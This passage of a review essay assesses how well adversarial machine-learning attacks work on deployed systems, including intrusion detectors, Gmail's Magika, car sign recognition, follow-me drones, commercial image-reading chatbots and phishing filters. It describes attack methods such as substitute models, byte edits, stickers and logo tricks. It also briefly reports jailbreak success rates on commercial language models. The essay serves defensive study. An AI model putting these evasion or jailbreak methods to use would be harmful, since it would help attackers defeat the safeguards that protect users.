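Comparing queries across all customers also increases the risk of false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues had none in their test on public collections of images and voice commands, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that harmless stills from a security camera look almost identical. It also reports that known attacks can bypass Blacklight. The paper describes another type of detector, which ignores similarity and counts how many of an account's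 queries lie close to the border between two answers, where adversarial examples tend to be. This should raise fewer false alarms on the camera stills, but it could raise them in a product like the phishing filter, where most of the uncertain pages were just unfamiliar.

More basically, monitoring works only if the attacker experiments on the operator's own service. An attacker who has the parameters that PGD needs can run every round on a private copy and send only the finished image. The detector then receives a single query with nothing to compare it to. The figure of 93 out of 100 therefore describes an attacker who knows everything about the model and still chooses to experiment on the monitored service. The 87 for the Square attack is more informative about a real service because that attack needs the service's answers.

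An attacker without the parameters can get some of the same advantage from a substitute model. They send the target varied, ordinary-looking inputs, train their own model on the answers and attack that model in private. Eykholt and colleagues accept that monitoring can't stop this and don't address model copying. However, adversarial examples computed on a substitute often fail on the target. If the first one fails and the attacker sends a slightly different version, the detector has two similar queries to compare.

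A single failed query to a security product may also be enough to get the attacker blocked, for example when a malware scanner recognizes a submitted file as malware. Most attack papers count all queries equally, whether or not the target flags them. Eykholt and colleagues mention an exception by Debenedetti and colleagues, who redesigned existing attacks so that the target flags fewer queries. The redesigned attacks still trigger a few hundred flags, which should be plenty to alert an operator.

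All of these trials used an academic dataset. A single simulated attacker sent all the queries, with no real customer traffic, and nobody had to decide how to respond to an alarm. The trials are good evidence that common attacks leave an obvious trail, but they don't show how many attackers a busy service would catch. That depends on how many false alarms its staff can tolerate.

### Changes that no traffic can match

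A network intrusion detection system monitors an organization's network traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Its model usually receives a list of features for each flow (an exchange of packets between two machines), such as how long the flow lasted, how many packets it contained and how long the longest one was. PGD can compute a list that evades the model, but the attacker has to send packets that produce it.

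Suppose a flow has four packets of 100 bytes each, and the gradient points toward a longest packet of 160 bytes with the average still at 100. Padding one packet to 160 bytes raises the average to 115. To bring it back to 100, the attacker would have to remove data from the other three packets until each was 80 bytes, or add small packets, which changes the packet count. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unwanted changes side-effect features. They can push the model's output in either direction, so the final flow may be easier to detect than the original.

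elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, collect many more difficulties of this kind. A feature that records whether a flag is set can only be 0 or 1, so a small step along the gradient has no meaning. Some protocol numbers are unassigned. Nobody can lengthen a flow while shortening the pauses between its packets in both directions, unless they also change the number of packets. Other features describe the replies of the machine under attack, which the attacker doesn't control. An outsider also has to guess which features the model uses in the first place.

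The altered traffic must then still work. A receiving machine discards packets whose headers give the wrong length, and changing the text of a command meant to break into a database will probably make it harmless. elShehaby and Matrawy note that researchers have not properly checked whether traffic altered by existing packet attacks is still malicious. An attack could therefore score well in a paper because the altered traffic no longer does anything.

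Programs and physical objects raise the same problem. A printer and a camera, for example, won't faithfully reproduce a change of a few brightness levels on a road sign. These obstacles don't prove that a system is safe, as Pierazzi and colleagues showed with a working attack on Android apps. Network traffic is probably harder to attack than apps, because an attacker writes the whole app but only one side of a network conversation.

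elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed attacks published since 2022 and found three approaches that might work for an outsider. The simplest is to add between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets and hope for the best. This needs no knowledge of the model, but it can backfire and make the traffic easier to detect. Another is to infer what the detector is doing from response times and processor load, which also vary for many unrelated reasons and take a long time to observe. The last is to record traffic from machines the attacker has already infected, train a substitute model on it, and then adjust only the duration, the number of packets and the number of bytes. The study that proposed this assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data, which is a lot to collect by eavesdropping.

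Some papers avoid these difficulties by assuming that the attacker has taken control of the detector and can read its verdicts. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that such an attacker could use trial and error and wouldn't need gradients.

### Out-of-date gradients

Operators retrain intrusion detectors because traffic and attacks keep changing, so an adversarial example computed on one day's model may have to work on the next day's. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with a public dataset of network traffic divided by day. They built three detectors, retrained them daily on a mixture of old and new data, and gave the attacker full knowledge of one day's model and direct control of its features. They then used that knowledge to attack the same day's model and the models of the next two days.

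They chart the results as accuracy and as F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Neither shows evasion on its own, because the attack altered harmless traffic as well as malicious traffic, and false alarms lower both scores. For evasion, the better figure is the share of malicious traffic that the detector missed, which follows from their detailed results. Under PGD it was:

| Detector | Before the attack | Current knowledge | One day old | Two days old |
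|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 0% | 49.9% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Support vector machine (a simpler, linear model) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58.4% under the attack with current knowledge, but it still caught 92% of the malicious traffic. Most of the new errors were false alarms on harmless traffic, which would create extra work for analysts but wouldn't help an intruder get in.

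Retraining clearly helped in this experiment, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples. In effect, it turned a white-box attack into a transfer attack, with the old model as the substitute. This is a reason for caution, because attacks transferred fairly well from an independently trained copy in the experiment by Mądry and colleagues. The support vector machine's complete recovery is also surprising, because the new model had learned partly from the same data as the old one, and someone should repeat the test.

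Three days are too few to establish a trend, and for the fully connected network the two-day-old attack did slightly better than the one-day-old one. A detector that misses 14% of malicious traffic is also far from safe. Retraining can make a model vulnerable to an example that its predecessor resisted, and it probably does nothing against random padding, which doesn't use the gradient.

### Is a simpler model harder to attack?

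In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, the same two researchers also looked for network designs that resist gradient attacks without any added defense. They tested about 2,200 configurations on an improved version of the same dataset, again with an attacker who knows the model and controls its features. Attacks succeeded more often on networks with more layers and, in general, on networks with more input features. But in some tests, a network with 12 features was easier to fool than one with 30.

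Their best design had one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU activation, which outputs zero for any negative input. At the largest change they allowed, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against this network, compared with more than half the time against deeper, adversarially trained networks. The small network was also faster to train and nearly perfect on unaltered traffic.

This result is attractive for an operator, but it may be partly an illusion. The paper attributes ReLU's advantage to gradient masking caused by the zeros. The seven defenses that Athalye and colleagues weakened or defeated also relied on spoiling the gradient. The 2026 tests used only standard attacks, so an attack designed for this network might do much better. The comparison with the deep networks is also uneven, because they used all 123 features and nobody tested a small network with adversarial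 training.

The attack was also unrealistic. It could change each numerical feature by up to half a standard deviation, and real packets did not have to be able to produce the resulting values. The paper calls its assumptions generous to the attacker. The paper is therefore better evidence of how neural networks respond to changes in their inputs than of what an intruder could do.

A less prominent finding in the paper is that attacks on the small network often failed to change its answer but made it much less certain, while the deep networks gave wrong answers with high confidence. This may matter more for a complete system than the main findings. A product that sends uncertain cases to human analysts, as the phishing filter does, could catch an attack on the small network but would not send them a deep network's confident mistake.

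### Shared weaknesses and repeated attempts

How much protection extra layers add depends on how often the layers miss the same attacks. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks, and the second layer then adds nothing. The phishing filter's classifiers all use the same screenshot, so a blurred logo could weaken several of them at once. An operator would have to measure how often this happens, and neither the description of Facebook's layers nor the intrusion-detection studies include that measurement.

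Layers can also depend on each other. In Gmail, a machine-learning model identifies the type of each file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacking this one component can degrade or bypass the whole malware pipeline. Every added component gives attackers a new target. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a successful attack on the software that prepares images for an object-recognition model, even though the model responded correctly. They warn against treating complex systems as all-powerful, since simple tricks still get past them.

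A determined attacker can also try again. Blacklight missed 13 of the 100 Square attacks on the hardened network. If an attacker can start afresh with a new account and a new image, and each attempt has the same 13% chance, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^5 \approx 0.50$$

The detector is therefore useful partly because other layers make new accounts expensive. Without those layers, a detector that catches 87% of attacks would delay the attacker only a little.

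How much a single success matters depends on the attacker's goal. One spam post earns almost nothing, so a system that stops 99% of posts may ruin the spammer's business. An intruder may need only one malicious file to reach one employee. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give the intruder a 63% chance of getting in, so it matters a great deal whether anyone notices the first few failures.

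## What have tests on deployed products found?

The most detailed published test of a product in service is an attack on Gmail's malware checks. Detailed scans are too slow to run on every attachment, so Gmail first looks for signatures of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type. Magika, a neural network that Google has also released as open source, is one of the programs that identify file types. Nasr and colleagues, who worked at Google, attacked Magika rather than the scanners. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another type of file, Gmail sends it to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs.

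At the time, Gmail ran Magika with the same parameters as the public version, so anyone who downloaded the code could mount a white-box attack on this part of Gmail.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The attack uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect Magika's output, tries many replacement values, keeps the one that works best, and repeats. Unlike PGD, which changes every pixel slightly, it changes a few bytes by any amount. To keep the malware working, it changes only bytes that don't affect what the file does, such as those in comments.

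| Model under attack | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Public Magika, even if the file no longer works | 5 | 90% |
| Public Magika, with seven common file types kept valid | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained private version, attacked through one substitute model | 10 | 35% |
| Private version with a new defense, attacked through 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

The 90% applies to Magika, not to Gmail. The test of the whole system used one malicious PDF, which the researchers chose because popular antivirus scanners didn't detect it. They also had to remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appears to send any file with that ending to the PDF scanner however Magika classifies it. Gmail then delivered the altered file to a second account the researchers controlled. The recipient would still have to open a file with no extension, which works only on some operating systems. The paper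 doesn't clearly report how Gmail treated the extensionless file before the researchers changed its bytes. The test therefore shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate for Gmail.

### The defense that Google deployed

Keeping a retrained version of Magika private would have given Google little protection, because an attacker who trains several substitute models and fools them all at once gets close to the white-box result. Adversarial training against changes of 10 bytes lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Even the smaller drop affects many people when a service handles billions of emails.

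The defense that worked best scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more. More rounds made the network much less accurate. The network is trained on scrambled files, so it can still recognize them, but an attacker without the key can't predict how changing a file will change the network's input. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Google has deployed the defense in Gmail, where Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still work.

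This defense makes the gradient hard to follow, like the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke, but Nasr and colleagues accept that a white-box attacker with the key would succeed. They claim only that the public version of Magika no longer helps anyone attack the private one, which is still useful to an operator.

The 50-byte figure probably makes the defense look stronger than it is. As with a phishing page, the attacker has little reason to keep the changes small. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that most common file formats have more than 1,000 bytes near the beginning of the file that can be freely changed. Changing many bytes at random can fool even the defended model. An operator needs to know how often an attacker succeeds when using all of those bytes, and how many failed attempts Gmail would allow first.

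### Stickers on traffic signs

Outsiders can't check which model a car uses to recognize traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used public models to design stickers and tested them against four borrowed or rented cars. The cars were all from model year 2023 or 2024 and came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the carmakers, the paper doesn't identify the four cars or link results to specific ones.

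Researchers tested stickers meant to stop a car from recognizing a STOP sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They rebuilt three published attacks and used two public models to compute the stickers for each. Of the four cars tested, one could recognize both signs and three could recognize only one, so each attack had ten combinations of public model, car and sign. The researchers drove past each sign three times.

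| Attack, by year of publication | Success on other research models, as first reported | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Of the combinations tested, 6.67% worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two that worked were both against the STOP sign in the same car, and they worked on every run. The attacks also ranked differently than they had in the laboratory. The 2022 attack had by far the best record, including a reported success on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed every time. Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the failures, because the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals, or better, when Wang and colleagues repeated the original white-box tests.

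Three runs per combination isn't many, because an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three about 5% of the time. All 84 runs in the other 28 combinations failed, so the typical success rate must be low, but one of those combinations could be an exception. Wang and colleagues reasonably reply that each run gives the car many chances to recognize the sign, and that the results never varied between runs.

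### Signs that the car remembers

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from a feature they call spatial memorization, which keeps a recognized sign in memory until the car has driven past it. They tested this by showing a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding the sign for up to a minute, and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the hidden sign.

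This makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose the car's approach consists of $m$ stretches, each long enough for it to recognize and remember a sign, and the attack works in each stretch with probability $p$. If the stretches are independent, then

$$P(\text{hide a real sign}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{fake a sign}) = 1 - (1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97%. The usual laboratory measure, which averages over all video frames, would be 50% for both.

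The independence assumption is doubtful, because a sticker that fools the car at 20 meters will probably also fool it at 19. If the attack always worked in either all the stretches or none, both figures would be 50% again. Wang and colleagues' own version of the formula depends heavily on this assumption. They average over memorization times from one second down to a twentieth of a second, although their experiments established only that one second is enough. At a twentieth of a second, the formula treats a car covering 30 meters at 30 mph as having about 45 independent chances to recognize the sign, and almost no sticker could fool the car every time.

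Memorization also doesn't explain the differences between the cars. The only car without this feature resisted every attack, while the car that missed the STOP sign had it. Wang and colleagues call memorization only "one potential major factor". The simpler explanation, that the cars' models differ too much from the public ones, could explain just as much.

The test conditions may have made the cars look safer than they are. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage, starting about 50 meters from the sign, so each car had roughly 22 seconds to recognize it. At 30 mph it would have had less than four. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

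UC Irvine (2025), where most of the researchers worked, gave a different impression when it announced that stickers can confuse self-driving vehicles and cited the number of rides given by Waymo's robotaxis, which the study didn't test. In the announcement, lead author Ningfei Wang described spoofing a stop sign as "much easier than we expected". Faking a sign may be more dangerous than hiding one, since a car that brakes for a sign that isn't there could cause a crash. For one of the attacks, the formula gives a 64% chance of faking a sign and a 12% chance of hiding one, based on tests with six research models. But the researchers tried only to hide signs from the commercial cars, so the study doesn't show how often a fake one would fool them. They told all four manufacturers about the results, and the paper doesn't report any fixes.

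### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Several of the same researchers later tested drones that follow a person, and this time the products were more vulnerable than the laboratory results suggested. These drones draw a box around the person in the camera image and try to keep it the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas to make the tracking model draw a smaller box. The drone's software then calculates that the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer.

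They computed the patterns on research models and made ten flights with each of three products. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 meters away. It came within 9 meters, close enough to catch with a net gun, in six flights and within 6 meters in three, but it never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir follow from only about 2 meters. The Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. With only ten flights per product, a result of six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

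In the laboratory, the pattern that worked on the drones averaged only 18.2% on models other than the one it was computed for. That score reflects how much the box shrinks in recorded video, so it isn't directly comparable with the results on real drones. A pattern that always halved the box would score only 50%, yet it would bring a real drone to half its original distance. A modest error in the model can therefore be enough to bring the drone closer, because the drone acts on that error.

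Only one of the umbrellas worked, and its pattern looks like a standing person. The drones may have followed it as a small picture of a person, with the optimization adding little. On the research models, umbrellas printed with an ordinary photograph of the person scored 36.0% on average, slightly more than the 33.9% for patterns of the same type as the successful one. The photographs did much worse when the person or the place changed, so they aren't a full substitute. The main results for the commercial drones don't include a photograph, which would have been an easy and useful comparison. The harm to the owner of a crashed drone is the same either way, but the distinction matters to anyone who cites the result as evidence about adversarial examples.

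Xie and colleagues notified the manufacturers, but the paper doesn't mention a reply. The researchers also point out that the person under the umbrella might be a stalking victim using the attack in self-defense.

### Models that anyone can query

Commercial AI models that accept images are much easier to test, because anyone with an account can send them one. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, altered photographs so that the models would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. This transfer attack used three public image models as substitutes.

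| Largest change to each pixel | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| 16/255, with a stricter test of success | 13% | 11% | 3% |

The success rate of over 90% in the paper's full title holds for the OpenAI models at the largest change, which is twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. In the first three rows, an attack counts as a success if a language model gives the descriptions of the altered image and the target picture a similarity score above 0.3. The stricter test requires the description to match every keyword the researchers chose for the target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". Most of the successes on GPT-4o therefore missed at least one keyword. The looser test is still reasonable, since a description that is only partly right about the target can be completely wrong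 about the original. But readers who don't know how the researchers defined success could interpret "95%" in quite different ways.

People can sometimes spot the changes too. Participants in a follow-up study, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), judged about 30% of the images from this attack to be altered. The study also describes a case where OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on the suspicious part of an image and expressed uncertainty about it, but still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

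Results for commercial models depend heavily on which attack the researchers use. Li and colleagues also ran an older attack at the same limit of 16/255, and it succeeded on GPT-4o only 2% of the time. Testing with that attack alone would have made GPT-4o look safe. A newer study, *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), had much less success than Li and colleagues. It tried to protect school exercises from AI cheating by altering their images so that an assistant would give a particular wrong answer. During development, its best settings produced that answer an average of 8.7% of the time on five OpenAI models. The two studies don't contradict each other, because getting one specific answer is harder than changing a description and the models were different.

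Comparisons between research models and commercial ones can mislead for a similar reason. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tests commercial models, including GPT-5.4, in a stronger attack setting, computing every attack on several substitute models and on varied versions of each image. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but if the attacks on research models are weaker, the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much harder the commercial models are to fool.

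Other papers show only examples. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) describes a preliminary check in which GPT-4V mistook altered pictures of cats for dogs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic making similar mistakes when researchers uploaded images through ordinary browser interfaces. In one example, all three described a picture of pizza as a scene with elephants. These examples are good evidence that current products can still fail this way, but they don't show how often, because the researchers chose which ones to print.

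Many studies of commercial models instead try to make a model answer a request it should refuse, which is usually called a jailbreak. Their results vary at least as much. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested attacks that combine text and images on nine open models and six commercial ones. The attack that worked most widely had little effect on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but both were particularly vulnerable to another attack that worked less well on the open models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that text attacks generally worked much less often on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 than on most open models it tested. But repeated attempts made one attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 several times higher.

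### What public access leaves out

Public access lets a researcher test the model that customers use, along with whatever checks the provider applies to each request. This is more realistic than attacking a laboratory copy, and a reviewer could reasonably give such a study the relevance mark for context. But many companies build larger ML systems around these models, and the researcher doesn't test those systems.

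Tests on deployed products are often still no larger than laboratory studies. Li and colleagues' main results come from 100 images from a 2017 research competition, and a further comparison uses 1,000. The sample is large enough to show that GPT-4o was easier to fool than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the images weren't chosen to resemble what customers upload.

The studies also lack real attackers and users. The researchers play the attacker, and a language model often judges the result. No user relies on the false description, so the studies can't show whether one would notice that something was wrong.

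The largest gap is in harm, because a chatbot that describes a pizza as elephants doesn't obviously hurt anyone. A more useful test would target a service where a wrong description matters, such as a marketplace that uses one of these models to reject photographs of banned goods. The attacker would need the model to describe a weapon as a toy while buyers could still see that it was a weapon. The altered photograph would have to keep fooling the model after the marketplace resized and compressed it, and the seller's account would have to pass the marketplace's other checks. The attack by Li and colleagues might work well there because it needs only one upload and small changes to the picture, but they didn't test it in such a setting.

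### When laboratory figures were too high or too low

Laboratory figures overstated the danger when an attack had to keep fooling the product for some time, because a single correct detection was enough to defeat it. The clearest case is hiding a traffic sign, at least from cars that store the signs they detect. The figures for Magika overstated the danger to Gmail because a simple rule about file names could override the model.

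The figures understated how well the attacks worked on the drones, where each small error brought the drone closer. They also understated the effect on the car that missed STOP signs, where attacks with reported success rates of 18.9% and 46.1% worked every time. Wang and colleagues don't know why the car was so vulnerable, but suggest that the carmaker may have tuned its system to avoid false alarms or may be using an older model design.

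The similarity between the research model and the product's model matters at least as much. The results for Magika carried over to that part of Gmail because the two models were identical. A researcher who can't see the product's model has to guess how similar it is, and the car tests show that this guess can be badly wrong.

A general success rate calculated from these studies would depend mostly on which products the researchers chose. In the car study, the rate is 6.67% over all 30 combinations, but it is 33% for the STOP sign in the one vulnerable car and zero for the rest. The studies also count different things: misidentified files, missed signs, drone flights and descriptions of photographs.

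The products tested also aren't a random sample. Researchers test what they can rent, buy, download or reach through an account, and a striking success is probably easier to publish than a failure. Internal fraud detectors and factory inspection systems are much harder to reach, and none of these tests include one. The figures also go out of date quickly. Google changed Gmail's model because of the study, and newer models have since replaced most of the commercial ones that Li and colleagues tested.

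## What have real attackers done, and what would have stopped them?

Researchers carried out the tests on Gmail, cars and drones, so they aren't evidence of what criminals do. But people use "real-world attack" for crimes, for flaws that security specialists find and report, and for academic simulations. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reserve the term for events outside academia in which someone intended harm. Few of the eight well-known cases they examined fit this definition. Most of the eight came from ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on machine learning that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

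| Case | What happened | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters got past a face check and stole $77 million | Crime |
| Proofpoint | Outsiders copied a spam filter's model and used the copy to evade the original | Disclosure to the company |
| Cylance | Outsiders found text that made an antivirus product accept malware | Disclosure to the company |
| Clearview AI | A badly configured server exposed a facial-recognition company's code and data | Disclosure to the company |
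| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by querying it | Academic study |
| Patterned hat | Researchers printed a patch that hides the wearer from facial recognition | Academic study |
| Voice login | Researchers played a sound that made a system accept the wrong speaker | Academic study |
| Bing | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results | Commercial dispute |

Raff and colleagues left out cases with no detailed second source and cases where people did everything by hand, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages. The second exclusion makes sense for a study of automated attacks, but it also removes the simple manual tricks that criminals seem to prefer.

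### One theft and three disclosures

The tax office used facial recognition to validate invoices. The fraudsters stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes (AI-generated video) to make the faces respond like a live person's, then invoiced the government under the stolen identities. This was evasion in a broad sense, because they deliberately deceived a model. But a more robust model would hardly have helped, since the face in the video matched the stolen identity. The system failed to establish that a live person was there. Raff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints or, better, registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

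The Proofpoint case comes closest to an academic attack. The spam filter left data about its assessments in the emails it processed, and outsiders used this data to train a substitute model and mount a transfer attack. Proofpoint could have made the attack much harder by leaving that data out of the emails. Raff and colleagues think no particular remedy was necessary, because the product had other layers that nobody had attacked, but that is a bit generous to the company.

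The Clearview AI case involved no adversarial example. The exposed code and data could have helped someone prepare a white-box attack, and correct server settings would have prevented the exposure. Raff and colleagues accept that after a leak like this, a company should also make its model more robust.

Cylance is the clearest exception to their argument. Its product had a list that protected certain harmless programs from false alarms. Outsiders worked out what text the list matched and added it to malicious files. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies here, because antivirus companies sell to home users and anyone can take the product apart. The case is also evidence against protecting a model by surrounding it with rules, since the outsiders exploited such a rule.

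### What phishers change

Criminals' methods are easier to study in phishing, because so many phishing pages are on record. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their paper for the lack of evidence that intruders use gradients, but adds no new search.

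They then turned to the roughly 9,000 pages from July 2022 on which the commercial phishing filter was uncertain. In the 100 that they examined closely, two researchers tried to infer how the phisher had evaded the filter. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

| Apparent trick | Count |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
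| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Four rarer tricks, such as background patterns | 27 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks requires knowledge of machine learning. But a blurry logo may also come from a careless phisher who had never heard of the filter, and Yuan and colleagues point out that only the phisher could confirm the intention. It is also unclear whether the blur caused the filter's uncertainty. The company could check by rerunning the filter with a sharp logo in place of the blurry one.

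A bigger problem is that the sample contains only pages that the filter was uncertain about. A fully successful adversarial example would have made the filter confidently wrong, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The case is good evidence that simple tricks give a modern filter trouble, but not that nobody uses sophisticated ones. Yuan and colleagues call the 9,000 pages false negatives (phishing pages that the detector missed), which overstates the phishers' success if the analysts then caught them.

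Phishing pages altered to get past the filter may also fool fewer people. Yuan and colleagues asked 470 people in the US to judge 15 screenshots each. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among the genuine ones, and the other half saw pages altered to evade a detector, including some of the 100 from the commercial filter. Participants recognized those real evasive pages more often than the ordinary phishing pages. The comparison is rough, because the ordinary pages came from a different, older collection and only 28 of the 100 evasive pages imitated brands in the study. Among pages the researchers had altered themselves, participants caught more than 80% of those with added misspellings but only about half of those with a new background.

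In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran about 451,000 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 through research detectors and inspected 6,000 of the pages that the detectors missed. For three of the four detectors that rely on logos, obvious changes accounted for between 56% and 76% of the misses. One phisher had written "facebook" in capitals. Up to 19% of a detector's misses involved an outdated logo, which may not have been a trick.

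In the remaining misses, the logo looked right to a person. One detector, Phishpedia, accepts a logo as a match if its similarity score is at least 0.83, and 190 of the 206 such pages that Ji and colleagues analyzed for it scored between 0.6 and 0.83. They suggest that this could indicate deliberate manipulation, but the evidence is thin. Every page in the group had to score below the threshold, because otherwise Phishpedia would have caught it, and an innocent change to a logo could easily produce a score of 0.7. Phishers also had no obvious reason to target a research detector, unless they were using it as a substitute for a commercial one.

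Ji and colleagues also altered the logos of 110 brands themselves and paired the pages with lookalike web addresses.

| Change to the logo | Pages that Phishpedia detected |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| PGD | 58% |
| Capitals changed to small letters or the reverse | 36% |
| Blurring | 32% |
| Different color | 18% |
| Logo removed | 11% |

Recoloring the logo works far better for a phisher here than running PGD. A gradient attack designed for the whole detector might work better than this PGD attack, but phishers seem to have little reason to build one.

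### Two evasion contests

The 2021 phishing contest was an authorized exercise in which contestants modified ten phishing pages to evade seven models. According to *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), by CUJO AI, the security company that supplied the detectors, each modified page had to look the same in a browser as the original, and a model counted as beaten if it assigned the page a phishing probability below 10%. Beating every model with every page earned the maximum of 70 points, and the number of queries decided ties.

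Four of the nine entrants scored 70. The teams in first place (320 queries) and third place (608 queries) relied on their knowledge of web pages instead of attack algorithms. Both disguised the phishing page's code with harmless-looking material and had the browser restore the page. The last-placed entrant sent 110,222 queries but scored only 3 points.

The contest is weaker evidence about which attacks criminals would choose. When the winning team, from the security company Kaspersky, started, a rival had already scored 70 points with 343 queries. To beat that score, the team had to save queries, which ruled out the standard attacks. A criminal with unlimited queries wouldn't have to avoid those attacks for that reason.

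The winning trick also depended on a weakness that a complete product needn't have, which is that the models used only the page's source code. The rules required the page to look the same after the attack, so a second detector that examined a screenshot would have received the same image of the phishing page before and after.

In the 2022 contest, Gao, Ampel and Samtani disguised the source code of ten phishing pages and took third place with 46 points out of 80. The third-place entry had earned full marks the year before, so the 2022 detectors may have been harder to fool, although the two contests' scores aren't directly comparable.

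### The case for ordinary security

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies shouldn't begin by making their models robust. Robust models cost more to train and make more mistakes on normal inputs, and an attacker usually has an easier way to reach the same goal. Someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis can change the medical record instead of computing an adversarial scan. Malware authors already have standard tools that hide a program's contents from an antivirus scanner.

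They recommend measures around the model to counter evasion. The operator can require customers to register before using it, add hand-written rules, retrain the model regularly so that prepared attacks go out of date, and have people check a random sample of its answers.

They support the argument with a simple calculation. Let $A$ be the normal model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is worthwhile when $z < pA$, ignoring the cost of training it. For example, if the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

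A successful attack often costs more than an ordinary mistake, though. If it costs $r$ times as much, their equation gives

$$z < \frac{r\,p\,A}{1 - p + r\,p}$$

For a model with 95% accuracy, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is then:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as a mistake | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 points | 48 points |
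| 0.01% | 0.0095 points | 0.94 points |

The general advice against robust models therefore holds only if attacks are rare or do little damage. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the legal system's reach.

When Nasr and colleagues trained Gmail's file identifier to resist small changes to files, its accuracy fell from 99% to 97%. If all mistakes were equally harmful, this trade would be worthwhile only if more than about 2% of files were attacks. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm as another mistake, one attack in roughly 5,000 files would be enough. Both estimates are optimistic about the robust model because they assume it stops nearly every attack.

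When Raff and colleagues include the cost of training, they compare this one-time expense with the cost of a single mistake. An operator should instead spread the training cost over all the answers the model will give before the next retraining. A robust model is therefore much more affordable for a large email service than for a small company with the same error rates.

Ordinary measures do well on the known cases, except Cylance. They would have prevented the Clearview AI exposure, and probably the tax fraud and the evasion of Proofpoint's filter. A screenshot check would have defeated the winning trick in the 2021 contest.

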